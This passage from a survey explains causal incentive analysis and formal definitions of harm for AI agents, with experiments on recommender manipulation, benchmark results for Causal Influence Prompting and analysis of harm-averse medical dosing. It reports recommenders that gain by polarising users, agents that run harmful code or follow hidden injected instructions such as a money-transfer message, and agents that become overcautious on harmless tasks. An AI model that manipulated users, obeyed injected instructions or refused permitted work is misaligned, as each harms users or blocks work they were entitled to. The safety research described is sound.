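The score of action a is the utility under a with Z set to Z_ā, the value Z would have had under the baseline action ā. This is a nested counterfactual of the kind described in the first section.

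For example, suppose clicks in the earlier one-reader case are 1 − D + 2O. The political post (D = 1) puts the reader off, but it also polarises the reader (O = 1), and a polarised reader clicks more. A recommender rewarded for clicks shows the political post, because it gets 2 clicks and the apolitical post gets 1. Now suppose opinion is the delicate variable and the apolitical post is the baseline, so we score each post by its clicks with O held at 0. The apolitical post scores 1 and the political post scores 0, so the recommender shows the apolitical one.

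Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to obtain the baseline. The most principled is to simulate a policy that the designers trust. If the designers can't do that, they can estimate how the delicate variable tends to change by itself, or hold it at its current value. Several earlier proposals are special cases of this approach. For instance, an agent that judges its plans by its current reward function treats the reward function as delicate and holds it fixed.

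For tasks with more than one step, the designers can't determine these scores by experimenting on the real system. They need a simulator or additional assumptions about the causal model.

### Experiments with path-specific objectives

The first experiment uses a small simulated world in which an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person and collects 10. If the designers had thought to subtract 11 for pushing, the same behaviour would have earned −1.

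The path-specific agent scores its actions as if the person stayed on the path, so the short way appears blocked and the agent takes the long way for a reward of 1. A third agent has the same objective but acts at random 10% of the time. It sometimes barges by accident, and then takes the short way because the person is already in the river. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty for barging.

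The second experiment uses a simulation of content recommendation that David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike built in 2020. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. Neural networks learn to recommend articles over 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps the best networks replace the worst. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, since earning loyalty through good service is fine. When scoring the networks to select the best, they set preferences to the baseline. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

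All three kinds of baseline reduced the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training. The simulated trusted policy, which here recommended articles at random, did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall noticeably, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Farquhar and colleagues plot the drift over time but don't quantify the reduction.

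Users' preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, because users in this simulation always become more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift, whatever its incentives, because it shows people the same topics repeatedly.

### Side effects, baselines and missing variables

Removing an incentive to influence something therefore doesn't stop an agent from influencing it. In the original one-reader example, clicks are 1 + D + 2O, so the political post gets one more click than the apolitical post even if the reader's opinion is held fixed. With opinion held at 0, the political post scores 2 and the apolitical post scores 1, so the recommender still shows the political post and the reader becomes just as polarised as before.

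Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their method is safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because many different things influence them. But they describe a case in which the content a user finds most interesting happens to radicalise them, and they say stability is hard to prove.

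The choice of baseline can also decide the outcome. Suppose a reader clicks only on posts that match their opinion, and their opinion follows whatever they see. If the baseline is the apolitical post, the method evaluates each post as if the reader's opinion were apolitical, so the recommender shows the apolitical post. It shows the political post if that is the baseline, and the reader becomes polarised. A company that used its existing recommender as the baseline could preserve that recommender's effects on its users.

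The method protects only the variables that the designers mark as delicate. If they mark only opinions, the recommender still has an incentive to get more clicks by choosing posts that make people check the site compulsively. Choosing which variables to mark is partly an ethical judgement, and some of them, such as beliefs, are hard to measure.

Kenton and colleagues found a subtler problem in an earlier redesign of the recommender. *Agent Incentives*, the 2021 paper behind the graphical tests, proposed rewarding the program for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The new diagram has no path from posts through later opinions to utility, so the incentive seems gone.

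But suppose the company trained the predictor on past clicks, which already reflect how posts changed people's opinions. If people reacted to posts differently, the click data would be different, so the predictor would be different, and so would the recommender's choices. The recommender is therefore still influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, by the definition in *Discovering Agents*.

The same diagram fits a predictor built by another method that avoids the problem, so we can't tell from the diagram alone whether the redesign is safe. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical tests are reliable only if no mechanism other than the agent's policy responds to another mechanism. Any system that learns its reward from data about people may violate this condition.

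### Diagrams written by language models

In the work described so far, human analysts draw the diagrams. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have a language model agent draw its own. The agent reads its task and builds a causal influence diagram with nodes for its possible actions, for outside factors, and for outcomes such as completing the task or violating someone's privacy. Before each action, it reads the diagram as text and considers the possible consequences. After each action, it can update the diagram with what it has learned.

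Hahm and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks:

- MobileSafetyBench, in which agents operate a simulated Android phone. The main tests used 35 low-risk and 35 high-risk tasks.
- RedCode-Exec, which has 4,050 cases of harmful code that an agent might run or write.
- AgentHarm, which has 176 harmful tasks, such as making ransomware, and 176 harmless ones.

The experiments used four models from 2024, all well behind today's best. The table shows RedCode-Exec results for a basic prompt, a prompt that tells the agent to put safety first, and Causal Influence Prompting (CIP). Each cell shows the percentage of cases the agent refused, then the percentage in which the harmful code had its intended effect.

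| Model | Basic prompt | Safety prompt | CIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 / 70 | 31 / 54 | 47 / 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 / 73 | 26 / 46 | 48 / 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 / 64 | 42 / 43 | 51 / 37 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11 / 73 | 22 / 60 | 35 / 52 |

CIP scored best on both measures with every model, though harmful code still succeeded in at least a third of cases. On the high-risk phone tasks, GPT-4o with CIP refused 80% of the time, 54 percentage points more than with a safety prompt. On AgentHarm it refused 87% of harmful tasks, a gain of 13 points.

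The method also makes agents more cautious on harmless tasks. GPT-4o and Claude completed up to 14% fewer of the low-risk phone tasks, mainly because they asked for consent before reading messages. Each action cost about three times as much with a diagram as without one. Using the cheaper GPT-4o mini to write the diagrams halved the cost on RedCode-Exec with almost no change in safety.

Another ten phone tasks contained hidden instructions, such as a message telling the agent to transfer money. With CIP, GPT-4o resisted seven of these attacks, up from one with the safety prompt, and Claude resisted all ten, up from seven. Gemini resisted one, up from none, and Qwen stayed at three. The hidden instructions sometimes led Gemini and Qwen to add false nodes to their diagrams, so an attacker can corrupt the diagram as well as the agent.

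Most of the gain on the phone tasks came from updating the diagram. When GPT-4o kept its first diagram throughout, it refused only 37% of high-risk tasks. Many of the risks in these tasks appear only after the agent opens a message. Updating the diagram made almost no difference on RedCode-Exec, where the harmful code is visible from the start.

These results provide little evidence about the theory of incentives. The software checks each diagram for cycles and disconnected parts but not whether its arrows are correct, and nobody applies the graphical tests to the diagrams. The comparisons also don't separate the effect of the causal arrows from the effect of keeping an up-to-date description of the risks. A plain list of possible consequences, revised after each action, might work just as well.

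### The objection that incentive analysis is only descriptive

*Incentive-Responsive Agents*, a November 2026 preprint by Su, questions how much incentive analysis can do in practice. It calls the analysis in *Agent Incentives* descriptive, because that analysis uses a causal graph to identify the incentives an agent already has. Su wants to build incentives into the software that runs an agent, for example by giving the agent more computing power or wider permissions when it performs well, and then measure whether its behaviour changes.

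Su supports this approach with the proposition that an agent's best action is the same under two incentive schemes if both leave it with the same available actions and payoffs. A scheme can therefore work only by changing what the agent can do, what it gains, or what it believes. Promising a bonus in a prompt changes at most what the agent believes.

To test this, Su gave language models 60 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and answering questions about documents, under four conditions, making 240 runs in all. Half the runs used a prompt saying that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success. This made no detectable difference. With a small model and one attempt per task, the success rate was 90% with a neutral prompt and 87% with the persuasive one (p = 0.62).

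Su also varied the resources. In half the runs, more valuable tasks went to a larger model that was allowed more reasoning, and every task got an outside check and a second attempt if the first failed. With the neutral prompt, success rose from 90% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. All of the gain came from 15 scheduling tasks, on which the small model had succeeded 60% of the time.

The second result shows that a stronger model with a second chance does better, which is not evidence that an agent responded to an incentive. Su also ran a much larger simulation, but programmed its agents to respond to incentives. Neither study used a causal influence diagram, so neither tests whether the incentives that such diagrams predict appear in real agents.

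Su is nonetheless right that a diagram can't show this by itself. It shows what an ideal agent could gain, and someone still has to check what the deployed agent does. The objection is weaker against path-specific objectives, which change the agent's payoffs and so could work by Su's standard. They did change the agent's behaviour in the ice cream example, though only in a toy world. Causal Influence Prompting changes only the text an agent reads, which by Su's account guarantees nothing. But Su accepts that text can shift a model's behaviour, and Causal Influence Prompting raised the refusal rate of all four models on RedCode-Exec.

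## Harm as a loss compared with a default action

Incentive analysis can show that a recommender gains by changing a reader's opinions, but not whether the change harms the reader. That requires a definition of harm. Most philosophers start from one that compares how well off a person is with how well off they would otherwise have been.

### The counterfactual comparative account

Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, gives the standard wording of the account. An event or action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. It benefits her overall if she would have been worse off. "On balance" is needed because one action can both harm and benefit a person. Someone who breaks your leg while saving your life has probably benefited you overall.

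The account explains why death usually harms the person who dies, because they lose the good years they would otherwise have had. It also covers victims who remain well off. Richens and colleagues give the example of a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings. The winner still has a lot of money, but would have had twice as much without the theft.

Philosophers often interpret "had it not happened" in terms of possible worlds. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, compares how a person fares as a result of an event with how she fares in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur. The result of this comparison depends on which world is closest, and Carlson shows how this can go wrong.

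In Carlson's example, a machine picks one of two coins and tosses it. Coin 1 pays the player $2,000 for heads and $1,000 for tails. Coin 2 costs the player $2,000 for heads and $1,000 for tails. If either coin lands tails, the closest alternative is that the same coin lands heads. Under the account, tails on coin 1 therefore harms the player, who would otherwise have won $2,000, and tails on coin 2 benefits the player, who would otherwise have lost $2,000. But nobody has a reason to prefer losing $1,000 to winning $1,000. Carlson concludes that the account can't explain why people have reason to avoid harm and seek benefit.

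The conflict arises because the account compares each result with a different alternative. If we compare both with not playing, tails on coin 1 is a gain of $1,000 and tails on coin 2 is a loss of $1,000, as one would expect. The formal definition makes the comparison explicit in this way, although Carlson tentatively argues that doing so doesn't help the account much in general.

The best-known objection, which the next section discusses, concerns preemption, where someone else would have done the damage anyway. Adam Wingårdh thinks such cases have limited force and offers a different argument against counterfactual accounts, which he calls the dominant accounts of harm. The London School of Economics (LSE) announces his paper in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026).

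### The formal definition

Richens and colleagues turn the account into a calculation that takes a structural causal model (SCM) of the situation, a utility function for the person affected, and a default action. The model contains the agent's action A, the outcome Y, and a context X that the action can't affect, such as a patient's medical history. The utility U(a, x, y) measures how well things go for the person, regardless of the agent's own goals.

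The default action, written ā, replaces the vague phrase "had it not happened". To find out whether a drug harms patients, one would normally compare it with a placebo, while for a negligent doctor one would compare what the doctor did with what clinical guidelines required. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default action to whoever is asking the question, an approach their critics dispute.

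If the agent took action a in context x and the outcome was y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ_{y\*} P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}.

The sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default action might have produced. The probability of each outcome comes from the three-step counterfactual calculation in the first section, with the action changed to the default. The "max" keeps the cases where the person would have been better off under the default and counts the others as zero.

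The benefit uses the same probabilities with the two utilities swapped:

b(a, x, y) = Σ_{y\*} P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(a, x, y) − U(ā, x, y\*)}.

An agent that hasn't acted yet doesn't know the outcome, so it needs the expected harm, which averages over the outcomes its action might have:

E[h | a, x] = Σ_y P(y | a, x) · h(a, x, y).

The result equals the person's average loss compared with the default, over every setting that fits the context. A gain in one setting does not cancel a loss in another.

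The default action always has zero harm because the formula compares it with itself. It is only a point of comparison, like the placebo in a drug trial, and Richens and colleagues stress that having zero harm doesn't make it a good action.

The formula also assumes that a setting determines what would have happened under the default. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that the philosophical account faces a problem if physical processes are indeterministic. An SCM avoids this problem because its functions are deterministic by assumption.

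### Two treatments with the same survival rate

The main example in Richens and colleagues is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction.

The causal model describes each patient by three facts:

- Half of patients are robust, meaning that they recover without treatment.
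- 40% are resistant to treatment 1. Patients on this treatment die only if they are resistant and not robust.
- 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Patients on this treatment die if they are allergic and otherwise recover.

The model treats these facts as independent. The chance of dying on treatment 1 is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so both treatments have a survival rate of 80%. A trial that recorded only deaths and recoveries would show no difference between them.

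Suppose a patient's utility is 1 if they survive and 0 if they die, and the default is no treatment. The table shows what each treatment does to 100 typical patients, compared with leaving them untreated.

| Effect on the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have survived anyway, and survives | 50 | 40 |
| Would have died, but survives | 30 | 40 |
| Would have survived, but dies | 0 | 10 |
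| Would have died anyway, and dies | 20 | 10 |

The expected harm is the share of patients who die but would have survived untreated. This is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefit is the share who survive but would have died untreated, which is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. Survival rates can't justify this preference because they are the same for both treatments, but treatment 1's lower expected harm can.

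The formula also applies to a patient who has already died. If they had treatment 1, the harm is zero, because everyone who dies on it would have died anyway. If they had treatment 2, they must have been allergic. Half of allergic patients are robust, so there is a 50% chance they would have lived without it, and the harm is 0.5.

The harm of treatment 2 depends on the independence assumption. If only robust patients were allergic, the treatment would kill 20 patients in every 100 treated who would otherwise have lived. If no robust patients were allergic, it would kill no one who would otherwise have lived. The survival rates would be the same in either case. A later section discusses how far data can resolve this question.

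### Benefit minus harm equals the gain in utility

In the example, benefit minus harm is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for treatment 2. Both equal the increase in the survival rate from 50% to 80%. Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues states that this always holds:

E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x].

In any one setting, the person either gains or loses compared with the default. A gain counts as benefit and a loss counts as harm, so benefit minus harm equals the change in utility. Averaging over settings gives the theorem. The theorem holds whether or not allergy and robustness are independent, because at a given survival rate, a treatment that kills more people who would have lived must also save more who would have died.

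An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to harm as such. It will accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit, even when some people are harmed and others benefit.

### Giving harm extra weight

To make an agent care about the difference, Richens and colleagues subtract harm from its score a second time. They define the harm-penalised utility as

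V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ · h(a, x, y),

where the number λ is the agent's harm aversion. With λ = 0 the agent simply maximises utility. A positive λ makes it harm-averse and a negative one makes it harm-seeking. By Theorem 1, the expected score equals

E[U | ā, x] + E[b | a, x] − (1 + λ) · E[h | a, x],

so each unit of harm needs 1 + λ units of benefit to make up for it.

With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and no treatment scores 0.5. Treatment 1 is the best choice for any positive λ.

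If treatment 1 isn't available, the agent has to weigh the lives that treatment 2 saves against those it takes. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, which beats no treatment if λ, the weight on harm, is below 3. If λ is above 3, the agent leaves everyone untreated, and 50 patients in 100 die instead of 20. A very harm-averse agent can therefore let many people die to avoid killing a few, and the mathematics doesn't determine the right value of λ.

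### The investment assistant

Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In another of the paper's examples, Alice invests $80 and expects a return that follows a normal distribution with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can do one of three things:

- multiply the investment, and so the return, by any number K from 0 to 20;
- make a clever trade that adds exactly $10 to the return;
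- cancel the investment and give Alice her $80 back.

The default is to leave the investment alone, which is the same as choosing K = 1.

An assistant that maximises the expected return chooses K = 20, which gives an average return of $2,000. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A risk-averse assistant subtracts from the expected return a penalty proportional to the variance, which measures how widely the return varies. With a weight of 0.002, the best multiple is 2.5, which scores 125, while the trade scores 90 and cancelling scores 80. With a weight of 0.004, cancelling scores 80, the trade scores 70 and the best multiple scores 62.5. No weight makes the trade the best option, although it is certain to leave Alice $10 better off than she would have been.

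The variance penalty treats all the risk in the final return alike, including the market risk that Alice took on before the assistant acted. The trade neither adds to that risk nor reduces it. A risk-tolerant assistant would rather take more risk for a higher return, and a risk-averse one would rather cancel.

A harm-averse assistant counts only the losses it causes, and the trade causes none. Multiplying the investment by 20 causes an expected harm of about $158 because it enlarges Alice's losses when the market falls. But the expected benefit is about 13 times as large, so the assistant still chooses K = 20 unless the weight λ exceeds about 11.9, in which case it makes the trade.

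The example shows that harm aversion and risk aversion can lead to different actions, but not that harm aversion is safer. An assistant with a harm aversion of 10 would gamble with Alice's money exactly as one that maximises the expected return would. Richens and colleagues say that harm-averse agents can still handle risk badly. Alice might prefer the risk-averse assistant's decision to cancel if she can't afford to lose $100.

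### Objectives that consider only what happened

One might try to avoid harm by choosing a better objective instead of using counterfactuals. Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it scores each case only by its action, context and outcome, using some function J(a, x, y). An agent can work out the average score from data alone. Expected utility and the rewards normally used in reinforcement learning are factual objectives. The harm-penalised utility is not factual, because computing it requires a causal model.

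One minimal standard of safety is that an objective should not be strictly harmful. An action is strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility for the person and a lower expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful if an agent could maximise it while taking strictly harmful actions. In the example, treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available. Maximising the survival rate permits either treatment, so it fails this standard.

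Theorem 2 states that the harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful when λ is positive. The proof is that if another action had at least as high an expected utility and caused less harm, it would have a higher score, so the agent would not have chosen the harmful one.

Theorems 3 and 4 are about changes in the environment, such as a new patient population in which the treatments work differently. They require the outcome to matter enough to the person that, for any two of the relevant actions, the best outcome of one is better than the worst outcome of the other. This condition would fail for a patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated.

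Under this condition, some change in how actions produce outcomes makes the person's own utility function a strictly harmful objective (Theorem 3). Richens and colleagues construct a world in which the default action and another action have the same expected utility, but the other action helps some people and hurts others. An agent that maximises utility has no reason to prefer the harmless default.

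Theorem 4 extends the result to every factual objective, provided there are at least two actions besides the default. An invented example, which reuses the two coin models from the first section, shows how the proof works. Suppose half of patients survive whether they get treatment A, treatment B or nothing, and consider two possible worlds:

- In world 1, treatment A has no effect on anyone.
- In world 2, treatment A reverses every patient's fate. It saves those who would have died and kills those who would have lived.

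In both worlds, treatment B makes survival a coin toss that has nothing to do with how the patient would have fared untreated.

| Action | Survival rate in both worlds | Expected harm in world 1 | Expected harm in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment A | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Treatment B | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An agent has to choose between A and B. Since the two worlds produce the same data, any factual objective gives each option the same average score in both. If the objective favours A, the agent makes the more harmful choice in world 2, and if it favours B, the agent does so in world 1. If the scores are equal, either choice is optimal and the agent may cause needless harm in both worlds. Retraining the agent after the change doesn't help, because the new data are also the same.

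Human feedback doesn't avoid the problem if it amounts to a fixed scoring rule. In the earlier example, raters could give a lower score to a death on treatment 2 than to a death on treatment 1, and the agent would learn to choose treatment 1. If the treatments later swapped effects, treatment 1 would kill some people who would otherwise have lived, and treatment 2 no longer would. But the survival rates would stay the same, so the agent would keep choosing treatment 1.

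Raters who understood what had changed could revise their scores, but those scores would then depend on the raters' own causal knowledge as well as the context, action and outcome.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems prove that a harmful change exists for each objective, but not that such changes are common. The proofs construct new environments, which need not resemble any that an agent is likely to meet.

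Theorem 3 depends on an exact tie in expected utility. An agent that maximises the person's utility never chooses an action with a lower expected utility than another, so it can be strictly harmful only when two actions tie. Near ties may matter more in practice. If treatment 2 saved 81% of patients instead of 80%, it would no longer be strictly harmful, and the agent would always choose it over treatment 1. For every 100 patients treated, treatment 2 would still kill between nine and ten who would have lived untreated.

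The proof of Theorem 4 also requires the agent to choose between the two non-default actions. A factual objective that rewards the default action is never strictly harmful, because the default has zero harm by definition. This exception has little practical use, since an agent with this objective would never treat anyone. Still, the claim that every factual objective fails is too broad without the restriction to non-default actions.

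The theorems also don't show that an agent can learn the causal model it needs. Worlds 1 and 2 produce the same data, so a harm-averse agent trained only on that data can't tell them apart either. Theorem 2's guarantee that it avoids strictly harmful actions holds only if it has the right model after the change. The comparison is therefore between agents that learn from outcomes and an agent that somebody has given extra information.

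Richens and colleagues acknowledge that nobody is likely to know the true model in a complex domain. They suggest using an approximate model or an upper limit on the harm. For treatment 2 the limit would be 0.2, since the treatment can't kill more people than the 20% who die while taking it. An agent that uses the limit is at least as cautious as its designers intended, but it may reject harmless treatments.

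### Choosing a dose of aripiprazole

To see how much harm aversion changes a realistic decision, Richens and colleagues applied it to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They took their model from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016), which combined five placebo-controlled trials with a total of 1,581 patients. The trials measured symptoms on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, which has 30 items, each scored from 1 to 7.

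Crippa and Orsini fitted a smooth curve to the average improvement over placebo. It rises to 8.1 points at 10 mg a day and peaks at 10.4 points at 19.3 mg, then falls slightly. A dose of about 10.4 mg achieves 80% of the maximum effect.

This curve describes only averages, so Richens and colleagues added variation between patients. In their model, the improvement of a patient taking dose a is

y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε,

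where f(a) is the function that bends the curve, θ₁ and θ₂ differ randomly from patient to patient, and ε is further random variation that doesn't depend on the dose. They set utility equal to y and made a dose of zero the default. A patient is harmed if their symptoms improve less with the drug than they would have without it.

An agent that maximizes only the average improvement chooses 19.3 mg a day, while one with a harm aversion of 100 chooses 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues consider a high harm aversion suitable because medical treatments should do far more good than harm.

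They also report that a lower dose can reduce the expected harm by 90% while reducing the effect by only 2%. By their formula, this dose is about 16.3 mg. At 17.3 mg, the harm falls by about 78% and the effect by less than 1%. Lowering the dose reduces harm with so little loss of effect because the average effect is almost flat near its peak, while the variation between patients keeps growing with the dose.

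The percentages make the harm look larger than it is. With the published parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of 10.4 points. Only about four patients in 1,000 would do worse at that dose than with no drug.

Even these figures are unreliable, because the model treats uncertainty about the average as if it were variation between patients. The variances it uses for θ₁ and θ₂, 0.03 and 0.10, come from Crippa and Orsini, where the variances measure how precisely the trials estimate the average curve. They shrink as researchers collect more data, however much patients differ. The trials can't directly show how much the drug's effect varies between patients.

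The recommended dose depends heavily on the choice of variances. If they were ten times as large, an agent with a harm aversion of 100 would recommend no drug at all. The study also leaves out side effects, which are a common reason for preferring a lower dose. It shows how to calculate a harm-averse dose from a model of individual patients, but it is not evidence that 17.3 mg is better for them than 19.3 mg.

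### Later uses of the definition

Richens and colleagues suggest extending the definition to tasks with many steps by subtracting the weighted harm of each step from an agent's reward, with a standard treatment policy as the default. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm in two ways. When one action is better on average than another, the harm rate is the share of people who do worse under the better action, and the harm value is the expected size of their loss. For treatment 2 compared with no treatment, both are 0.1. In the dose study, the harm rate is four patients in 1,000 and the harm value is 0.005 points.

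*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers systems that give a human expert a shortlist of possible answers. A system causes harm if the expert would have been right alone but gets the answer wrong with the shortlist. The comparison starts from the expert's unaided answer and considers what would have happened with the system, whereas Richens and colleagues would start from what the expert did with the system and ask what would have happened without it. Designers choose the highest average harm they will accept, and the method looks for settings that keep the average below that limit.

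*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm an AI system believes its decision would cause as the expected gain in utility, under the system's own model of the world, from taking a default decision instead. The paper proves that the system's observable behaviour puts limits on this quantity, so an outsider can estimate it without seeing its world model.

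## Harm as causing an outcome below a default level of welfare

The counterfactual comparative account has a strange implication in cases of preemption, when something else was about to do the same damage. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so by this account the heart attack didn't harm him.

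Bradley's other main objection is that the account treats failing to benefit people as harming them. In a well-known example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, yet it sounds wrong to say that Batman harmed him.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) propose a definition that uses a formal theory of causation to address preemption and a default utility to address failures to benefit. An outcome can count as a harm only if it falls below this default level of welfare. A talk by Jonathan Richens prompted their work, and his group and theirs have since published criticisms of each other's definitions.

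### Actual causes

The usual test for a cause asks whether the outcome would have happened but for the event. Batman's heart attack fails this but-for test, since he would have died anyway. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a broader test, and in 2015 Halpern published a revised version, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. Beckers and colleagues put it in contrastive form, meaning that an event, rather than a particular alternative, causes one outcome rather than another. In a given setting, X = x rather than X = x′ is an actual cause of φ rather than φ′ if three conditions hold:

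- **AC1.** X = x and φ both happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that φ′ would have happened if X had been x′ and every variable in W had kept its actual value. φ and φ′ can't both be true.
- **AC3.** X contains nothing superfluous. If X combines several events, no smaller combination meets the first two conditions.

Under AC2, we change the event while holding the variables in W at their actual values, and see whether the outcome changes. When W is empty, this is the but-for test. AC3 stops us from saying that a driver's speeding and choice of radio station together caused a crash if the speeding alone satisfies AC2.

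To apply this to Batman, we need a model that distinguishes the two ways he could die. Let S be 1 if his heart stops, which happens if he has the heart attack. Let K be 1 if the cannonball kills him, which happens if it hits him while his heart is still beating. He dies if S or K is 1. In fact S was 1 and K was 0. Without the heart attack, K would have been 1 and Batman would still have died. But if we hold K at its actual value of 0 and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack was an actual cause of his death.

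This result depends on K being in the model. If the model includes only the heart attack, the cannonball's arrival and the death, there is nothing suitable to hold fixed, and the heart attack by itself fails the test. Beckers and colleagues accept that people can argue about the right model, but say they can't have that argument until they make the causal structure explicit.

### The conditions for harm

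The definition adds three things to a causal model: a variable O for the person's whole outcome, a utility u for each possible outcome, and the default utility d. If the actual outcome was o, the action X = x harmed the person if there is an alternative x′ that satisfies both of these conditions:

- **H1.** u(o) < d. The outcome was worse than the default.
- **H2.** X = x rather than X = x′ caused o rather than some better outcome o′.

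The action strictly harmed the person if the same alternative also satisfies a third condition:

- **H3.** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would have happened under x′ with nothing held fixed.

H3 is included because the better outcome in H2 may occur only when we hold some of the variables fixed, so it may have been impossible in practice. Under H3, there is no strict harm if the alternative would have led to a worse outcome than the actual one.

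If the default is that Batman is alive, his heart attack meets all three conditions. H3 holds because he would have died anyway. The same reasoning applies to a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. Under this definition the drone harms the refugees, although it would not under a but-for test.

Under H2, an action also does no harm if no alternative would have been better. Suppose a patient has an incurable disease and the best option is surgery that gives only temporary relief. The surgery does no harm, even though the patient ends up below a default of good health.

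The definition considers every alternative in the model instead of only the closest one. In another example, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, and would otherwise have sprayed both. This counts as harm because he could also have left Batman alone. Comparing it only with the closest alternative, spraying both eyes, would suggest that he did Batman a favour.

### Golf clubs and tips

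Batman kept the golf clubs, which caused Robin to have none. That is worse for Robin than having them, so H2 holds, and whether Batman harmed him depends on H1. Beckers and colleagues set the default at having no clubs, because nothing in the story entitles Robin to expect any. H1 therefore fails, so Batman did not harm Robin.

Now suppose that Batman is a professional golfer, Robin has been his caddy for years, and Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every season. Robin having clubs is now a plausible default, and relative to it Batman harms Robin by keeping the clubs for himself. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The causal structure and the utilities can be the same in all these cases, so only the default can explain the different verdicts.

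### The self-driving car

Beckers and colleagues apply the definition to a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It would hit the stationary car within 8 seconds, but the manufacturer's rules allow a driver 10 seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. He would have suffered much worse injuries if the car had carried on.

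Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. The default is being unhurt. The table shows the outcome of each option.

| What the car does | Does it hit the other car? | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Steers into the fence (actual) | No | 0.5 |
| Carries on | Yes | 0 |
| Carries on, with "no collision" held fixed | No | 1 |
| Alerts Bob, if he is right about his driving | No | 1 |

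The manufacturer's model has only two options, hitting the fence and carrying on. Bob's utility is below the default, so H1 holds. H2 holds because he would have been unhurt if the car had carried on and the collision had still not happened. The car therefore harmed Bob, but it didn't strictly harm him, because carrying on would in fact have led to the collision. The manufacturer can say the harm was justified.

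Bob says the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back. If alerting him is a third option and he is right about his driving, H3 holds for that alternative and the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute, but their analysis shows that it is about which options to include and what Bob could have done in 8 seconds.

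The manufacturer decided what the car could do, so a model that includes only the car's own options can hide a harmful design. An investigator can avoid this by treating the design decision as the action and comparing the chosen design with others.

### Default actions and causal paths

Beckers and colleagues have two main objections to the definition of Richens and colleagues, which measures harm against a default action. In the first, a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, the doctor took the default action, so the harm is zero under this definition, as it would be for any doctor who followed the guidelines.

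Richens and colleagues reply that one can choose a different comparison. The drug harmed the patient compared with no treatment, but the doctor did no harm compared with the guidelines. This answers the objection but leaves the question "Was the patient harmed?" without a single answer. Richens and colleagues accept this because they think the question is ambiguous until someone names a comparison.

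The second objection concerns preemption. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. Richens and colleagues address this by measuring harm along chosen causal paths. They ask what would have happened if Alice had not stolen the clubs and Eve had still done nothing, as she actually did. Bob would then have kept his clubs, so Alice's theft harmed him directly.

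Beckers and colleagues note that a modeller can often choose paths that give the same result as AC2. But Richens and colleagues give no rule for choosing paths, so the modeller can pick whichever ones give the verdict they want.

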